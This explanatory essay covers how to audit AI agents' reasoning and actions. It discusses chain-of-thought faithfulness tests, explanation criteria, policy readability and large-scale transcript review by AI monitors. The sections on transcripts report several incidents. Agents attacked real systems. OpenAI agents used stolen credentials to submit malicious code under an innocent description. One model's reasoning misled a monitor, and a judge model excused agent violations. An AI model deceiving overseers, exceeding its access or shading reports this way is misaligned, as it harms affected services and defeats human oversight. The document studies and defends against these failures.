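Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Seek Evidence*, built an agent that estimates how likely a chest X-ray is to show a given condition. It can call a tool that looks for evidence in the image and returns a score, sometimes with the region that the score came from. To test the tool, the researchers masked the region it had chosen and ran it again. The score didn't fall, because the tool chose the next most suspicious region and gave it nearly the same score. The unchanged score therefore doesn't show that the first region was irrelevant to the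 original result, since the second region acted as a backup.

Masking regions that human experts had marked lowered the tool's score by 0.133, but masking random regions lowered it by 0.084. Nearly two thirds of the effect therefore came from covering part of the image, regardless of which part.

Huang and colleagues then masked the region the agent had used in each of the 77 cases where it had adopted evidence. The agent's average squared error rose from 0.441 to 0.470, and they conclude that the evidence contributed to its decisions. That is plausible, but they report no random masks for these cases, and random masks had a large effect on the tool. They also describe the evidence score in this version of the agent as "non-visual", so it is unclear how the masked region affected the decision.

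The refund agent could defeat a test in the same way. If an auditor deletes the order's age from its notes, the agent may look up the order again and pay the refund as before, so the auditor has to change the age everywhere the agent can find it.

### Editing the words or the internal state

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared text edits with activation patching on the same questions, which concern invented names and take two to six steps. Suppose the prompt asks for the employer of Dax's neighbour, and the model writes that the neighbour is Mip and that Mip's employer is Tor. The researchers replace Mip with Zul in the first step. According to the prompt, Zul's employer is Fen, so if the answer depends on the written step, it should change specifically to Fen.

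They made this change in two ways. First, they replaced "Mip" with "Zul" in the text and let the model continue. Second, they left "Mip" in the text but overwrote the model's internal state at that word with the state from a run in which the model had written "Zul". The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B.

| Intervention | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Edit the written step | 88.2% |
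| Patch the internal state at that step | 76.9% |
| Patch the internal state at an unrelated place | 11.3% |
| Patch the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |

On the matched items, 111 answers changed only after the text edit and 14 only after the patch. The gap was widest on the easiest questions. It was 20.2 points on two-step questions and 6.6 points on six-step questions. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the answer depends on the reasoning, and that people should treat scores from these edits as upper limits.

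They worry that a model may follow an edited text even if it originally reached its answer by another route. The refund agent might pay because of a threat, yet pay nothing if someone writes "Pay nothing" into its reasoning. But patching may understate the dependence. It replaced the state at only one layer, so earlier layers still carried the original name. Even patching the fact itself produced the predicted answer only 83 per cent of the time. The true figure may lie between the two.

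A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, did much worse on long questions. Patching produced the predicted answer in 68.4 per cent of two-step cases and 29.7 per cent of six-step cases. The researchers used only runs with a correct answer in the required format, which left 224 of 250 runs for the larger model and 120 for the smaller one. The filter that Pan and Pan warn about could therefore have affected the comparison.

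### Tests that check different claims

Tests can disagree even if researchers carry them out perfectly. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) built a model that uses four features to give an input a score of 20. They applied three common tests to three explanations of that score. Each explanation assigns a number to every feature, and the table lists the two features each explanation ranks highest.

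| Top features | Score lost if only these remain (lower is better) | Score lost if these are removed (higher is better) | Error in the predicted effect of each feature (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 19 | 14 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 13 | 15 | 25.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 14 | 19 | 28 |

Each test favours a different explanation. Shanklin and colleagues argue that each test checks a different claim, so none is mistaken. The claims are that the named features are enough to support the score, that the score depends on them, and that the numbers predict the effect of changing each feature.

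The choice affects US lenders, who must give the principal reasons when they refuse credit. Under the official interpretation of the rules, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed comparing a rejected applicant with an approved one, using Shapley values to divide the difference in their risk scores among the factors, and naming the factors with the largest shares.

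Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
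| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries, but correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the last column has the same weakness as any "but for" test. If either of two bad factors is enough for a penalty, neither seems to matter. Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal rules don't settle how to treat such combinations, but they think comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified better suits the purpose of the notices, since the notice should show where the application fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers' method allows this, but their illustration used a much stronger applicant for comparison.

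An auditor of the refund agent faces the same choice. "The order was 12 days old" could mean that the age was enough for the agent to grant a refund, or that the agent would have refused an older order, and the auditor has to decide which claim to test before choosing a test.

### Can training make a model more faithful?

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, trained three small models to depend more on their written reasoning. Their method has four steps:

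1. The model answers a question with step-by-step reasoning.
2. Software replaces one step with an irrelevant fact from a similar subject, and the model continues from there.
3. The step's score is the fall in the logarithm of the original answer's probability. A score of 1 means that the answer has become about 2.7 times less likely.
4. The researchers train the model on the continuations with scores from 0.5 to 8, adding the correct answer to many of them.

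The average score rose for every model on all three sets of test questions, and for Qwen3-8B it went from 0.58 to 1.33 on school maths and from 0.09 to 0.45 on yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. The training used the same score, but two other measures also rose. One cuts the reasoning short, and the other replaces a step while keeping the later ones fixed. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, although Mistral-7B answered 41 per cent of the school maths questions correctly, against 50 per cent for the comparison model.

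Mendi and Bent also tried to use reinforcement learning to train a model to be faithful. The model earned 1 for a correct decision, plus a bonus of 0.3 if cutting its reasoning short would have changed the decision. They trained it three times with the bonus and three times without. The table shows their measure of how much the content of the reasoning matters, which is how many more decisions changed with filler than with half the real reasoning.

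| Training | Effect of content, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| Reward for correct decisions only | 4.6, −7.0, 11.0 |
| Reward with the bonus | 8.0, 11.0, 6.3 |

No trained model exceeded the untrained one. Runs with the same reward differed so much that comparing one run per reward could have led to almost any conclusion.

Several differences between the studies could explain why only LIFT reports gains. LIFT has no neutral filler or other placebo, so a model would score well if any strange sentence threw it off. The training may even encourage this, because it discards low-scoring continuations, in which the model typically ignored the irrelevant fact or corrected itself. When Swaroop and colleagues gave the correct answers no weight in training, Qwen3-8B's score on school maths rose to 3.14, but its accuracy was only 39 per cent, compared with 87 per cent under the standard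 training. As in Khanzadeh's audit, a model that corrects a planted error scores badly.

LIFT's apparent gain may also be partly due to training that harmed the models it was compared with. Swaroop and colleagues had trained those models on final answers alone, and Mendi and Bent found that similar training damaged their own model's reasoning. The quality of the decisions it made with reasoning fell from 0.536 to 0.367 on a scale from 0 to 1.

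Mendi and Bent's training may have been too weak. The model learns from differences in reward among eight attempts at the same prompt, and in their original set-up about 15 of every 16 groups of attempts showed no difference. A run with more varied attempts reduced this to about 3 in 16 without improving the decisions, but they don't report its effect on faithfulness. They also suggest that their bonus rewarded the wrong thing, since a model can earn it by depending on whether a block of reasoning is present, whatever the block contains.

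Testing LIFT's models with neutral filler would help distinguish between these explanations. Swaroop and colleagues themselves warn that a model trained with LIFT could appear more faithful than it is.

### Trying the test on a known cause

A shop can check a test of faithfulness by using it on agents whose reasons it already knows. Suppose it builds two refund agents. One pays according to the order's age in its written reasoning. The other writes the same reasoning but has a planted rule to pay 80 dollars whenever the ticket contains a threat. For tickets with a threat, the shop edits the age in the reasoning and lets each agent continue:

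| Edit to the reasoning | Correct payment | Agent that follows its reasoning | Agent with the planted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "12 days" becomes "45 days" | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| "12 days" becomes "twelve days" (placebo) | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The shop knows the correct payment after each edit, so it can tell an agent that follows the new age from one whose payment merely changes. As in a replay, the placebo shows how often the payment changes without good reason. The shop should count every run, including those where the agent's original payment was wrong.

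A faithfulness test that keeps only correct answers can miss unfaithful reasoning, as Pan and Pan's experiments with planted answers show. They told DeepSeek-V4-Pro to rely on a stated value. That value was wrong in 12 of the problems, and the model gave it as its answer all 12 times. In one of these cases, the model reached the right number in its reasoning but still answered with the planted one. A good test should flag that reasoning as unfaithful, but a filter for correct answers would have removed all 12 cases.

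A planted rule that always applies is easy to detect, but real influences may be weak, like the patient's sex in the thyroid cases, so the shop could also plant a rule that changes only one refund in 20. If it tests 20 refunds, the chance that the rule affects none of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. With 100 refunds, the chance is about 0.6 per cent.

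## Can people read the trace?

A trace can give the exact cause of an action and still be useless to an auditor who can't follow it. The tree that Bastani and colleagues distilled for a running robot has 9,757 nodes, but explaining one action means reading only one path through it. If the tree were perfectly balanced, no path would have more than 13 tests, while the longest path in a lopsided tree might have 20 or so. By contrast, a small neural network with eight inputs, two layers of 16 units and four outputs fits on a page, but each action takes 448 multiplications, and none of the intermediate results has a name.

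Simulatability is how easily a person can work through a policy and arrive at its action. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), which trains tree policies, defines it more strictly as a person's ability to contemplate the whole model at once, which is possible only for small trees. An auditor checking one disputed refund needs to follow only one path through the tree, but to find out whether the agent would ever refund a 45-day-old order, the auditor has to understand the whole policy or have a solver search it.

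### Measuring readability without readers

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measured both kinds of simulatability without asking anyone to read a policy:

1. They took neural networks that other people had trained to do 16 tasks well.
2. They trained about 40,000 simpler policies to imitate these networks. The simpler policies were linear formulas, decision trees, trees whose tests combine several inputs, and small networks.
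3. They rewrote policies as plain Python that carries out one operation after another, which they call "unfolding".
4. They ran the programs on the same type of processor. The time per action stood in for the effort of following one decision, and the program's size in bytes for the effort of reading all of it.

One unfolded policy drives a weak car out of a valley. With its numbers rounded, it amounts to this:

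```
left  =  0.97*position - 30.8*velocity + 0.58
coast = -0.21*position + 22.6*velocity - 0.63
right = -0.76*position +  8.2*velocity + 0.05
choose the action with the largest value
```

If the car is at −0.5 and moving right at 0.01, the values are −0.21, −0.30 and 0.51, so it pushes right. If it is moving left at the same speed, they are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so it pushes left. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but the code contains no description of the strategy, which is to push in the direction of motion until the car swings high enough to escape.

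The rewriting was necessary because, before it, policies of the same type had nearly the same scores whatever their size, even though people in earlier user studies had found larger trees harder to understand. After the rewriting, the two measures ranked the types differently. Trees were more readable than networks when measured by running time, but a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by program size.

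| Tasks | Policies trained | Performance against the original networks | Type that tended to do best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic control, such as balancing a pole | About 35,000 | Almost always matched them | Small networks |
| Simulated robots | About 5,000 | Fell short on average | Not reported |
| Atari games, with objects already identified | About 400 | Fell short on average | Trees |

Kohler and colleagues compared the readability and performance of the best policy of each type on each task. Simpler policies did not always perform worse. For landing a spacecraft, policies could be simpler up to a point without losing reward, and a small network offered the best compromise between readability and performance. In Pong, a tree offered the best compromise, and the least readable policies failed to solve the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that keeping a policy simple can help it generalise.

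Tasks with many inputs were the hardest to solve with readable policies. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 inputs, and made a robot run using 17 inputs, but none solved the game Seaquest, which has 180. In a statistical model that predicted running time from task features, the number of inputs accounted for 81 per cent of the total importance.

Running time is a crude substitute for human effort. A processor multiplies two decimals about as easily as it compares them, but a person finds multiplying harder. The measures also ignore what the variables mean. Renaming "position" to "x17" wouldn't change the running time, and neither measure would reveal a wrong name, as in the robot controller that labels positions "vel". Kohler and colleagues also note that they did not study policies in which many weights are zero, and that the unfolded size of a program with loops would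 change from one step to the next.

The measures were validated against earlier work, not by testing readers. The running times agree with user studies in which people found trees easier than formulas. The program sizes agree with Zachary Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to grasp than a very deep tree. Since the two measures disagree about trees and networks, almost any result would have matched one of these views.

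### What happens when people try

Studies with real readers are rare in this field. Verma and colleagues wrote that experiments can't easily demonstrate interpretability, and Hu and colleagues left human studies of their factory schedulers to future work. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) suspect that such studies are rare because it is hard to recruit participants who understand both programming and the task. They proposed a score based on how well a language model can explain a program.

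In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 people worked out what each of three policies for balancing a pole on a cart would do in five situations. The policies were a decision tree, a list of rules and a neural network. Participants were significantly faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as easier to understand and use. The researchers had already simplified the network to make the arithmetic manageable. When participants later saw the full version, they consistently said they would have given up. The study reports ratings and times, but not how often people predicted the right action.

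The researchers trained a tree with gradual tests, then converted these to yes-or-no tests that a reader could follow easily, so the readable tree was not quite the policy they had trained. The conversion made almost no difference for balancing the pole, but for landing a spacecraft it cut the average reward from 98 to −88.

Written explanations can take too much effort to use. *Why?* (2021) compared text with a visual display of an agent's policy, and about ten people rated each. People who read the text took longer on the tasks they finished and abandoned many others. The lowest rating of the display for ease of processing was higher than the highest rating of the text.

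The evidence is thinner for programs. In *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022), people used short logic programs to predict which of two angles a robot would take. They did better than guessing, but the paper describes the study as minimal.

These studies concern what a policy will do. An auditor also needs to know which part of a record caused the action, and *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tested whether people can identify this in a model's written reasoning. Participants read the reasoning up to a certain step, then picked which of four earlier steps would have changed that step if removed. The correct answers came from measurements on the model. People often chose the wrong step, even though none of the wrong options was designed to mislead and high scorers earned a bonus. An auditor could therefore understand every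 sentence of the refund agent's reasoning and still be wrong about which one led to the payment.

### More transcripts than anyone can read

Even if each trace is readable, there may be too many for people to read. In July 2026 Anthropic used an AI-run search to go through about 141,000 transcripts of security exercises and found three incidents in which Claude had attacked real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them. Reading the searched transcripts more carefully would not have revealed it.

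Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 per cent, which Claude then read. A person spending ten minutes on each and working 1,800 hours a year would need about 850 years to read them.

The wider search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This gives only limited reassurance, because a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). The first scan would also have filtered out any misconduct that left no sign of internet access.

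A smaller set of transcripts can be just as hard to read if each one is long. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and it wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

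The investigators tried to spot-check this work but found it difficult, because a snippet made little sense without a lot of context. They still found errors, including an analysis that left out a large amount of data and another that reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model's summaries also tended to reflect the point of view of the agent they described. One summary did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description. A second reviewing model's output stated that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the submission.

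GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that took part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have detected a lie. METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, though nobody could have done the investigation by hand in the time available.

### The reader's verdict needs a cause too

When a model labels a transcript harmless, the audit depends on another decision by a neural network, which nobody has traced. The model can give a reason for the label, but that reason is no better evidence than the refund agent's own explanation.

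An auditor can at least test the reader by changing what it reads. Anthropic did this with the monitor that Mythos 5's reasoning had misled. The researchers removed that reasoning and left the tool calls, their results and the user's messages. The share of actions that the monitor flagged rose sharply:

P(flag) ≈ 0.01

P(flag | do(reasoning removed)) ≈ 0.5

Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would be a mistake, however. In the incident involving an internal research model, the monitor flagged the harm only because the agent had noticed it and written about it. The monitor flagged nothing when given the actions alone. An auditor could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate a flag from either run, though this would produce more false alarms.

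Anthropic's researchers also used models to classify results and could not check every label by hand. They trust comparisons, such as the one above, more than any single rate, because a model's strictness doesn't create a difference between two conditions if it is equally strict in both.

### Rules, planted cases and spot checks

A program can check for some violations without a model's judgement. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 125 rules about forbidden actions, which a program checks against an agent's tool calls and the logs of the services it uses. The researchers compared this with a language model that received the full conversation and the source code of the checks. Across more than 2,000 runs, the program found 27 safety violations, and the model missed 12 of them. When they also gave the model the service logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms.

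The model, Gemini 3 Flash, had all the evidence it needed and could read the rules, but it did not apply them reliably and sometimes excused the agent's behaviour. It is a light model from 2025, so a stronger one might do better. The comparison also favours the program because it counts only violations that a rule defines, and no such rule can detect that the agent paid a refund because of a threat.

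Rules can also check a model's explanations. Hu and colleagues suggest a rule for language models that describe their scheduling programs. The description may include only concepts that appear in the program, and it must be correct about whether each one counts for or against a choice. This rule would catch an invented reason, but not a misleading emphasis.

Where judgement is unavoidable, an auditor can measure how often the reader fails by planting known violations. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes software that does this for agent transcripts. One model plans a set of edits that would break a rule, another makes them one by one so that the transcript stays coherent, and a third can confirm that the result is a violation. Suppose a shop plants 100 improper refunds and its reader finds 90 of them, along with 45 real ones. If the real ones are as easy to spot as the planted ones,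 there are about 50 real ones in total and the reader has missed about five. If the real ones are harder to spot, the reader has missed more.

Spot checks by people work well for common errors and badly for rare ones. If people check n randomly chosen transcripts that the reader has cleared and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 per cent confident that the share of missed cases is below about

3 / n

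Checking 3,000 transcripts would therefore put an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on the share, which still allows about 9,200 missed cases in 9.2 million transcripts. If the reader had missed only ten, people would have to read about a quarter of the transcripts for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

*Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) uses people's time more sparingly. One model labelled the agents' transcripts, and people reviewed a sample of those it had flagged. For 1,245 transcripts that it had cleared, a second model checked all 21,419 turns, and people settled every disagreement. This directs people to the doubtful cases, but they never see a case that both models wrongly clear, as could happen if both tend to accept an agent's excuses as valid.
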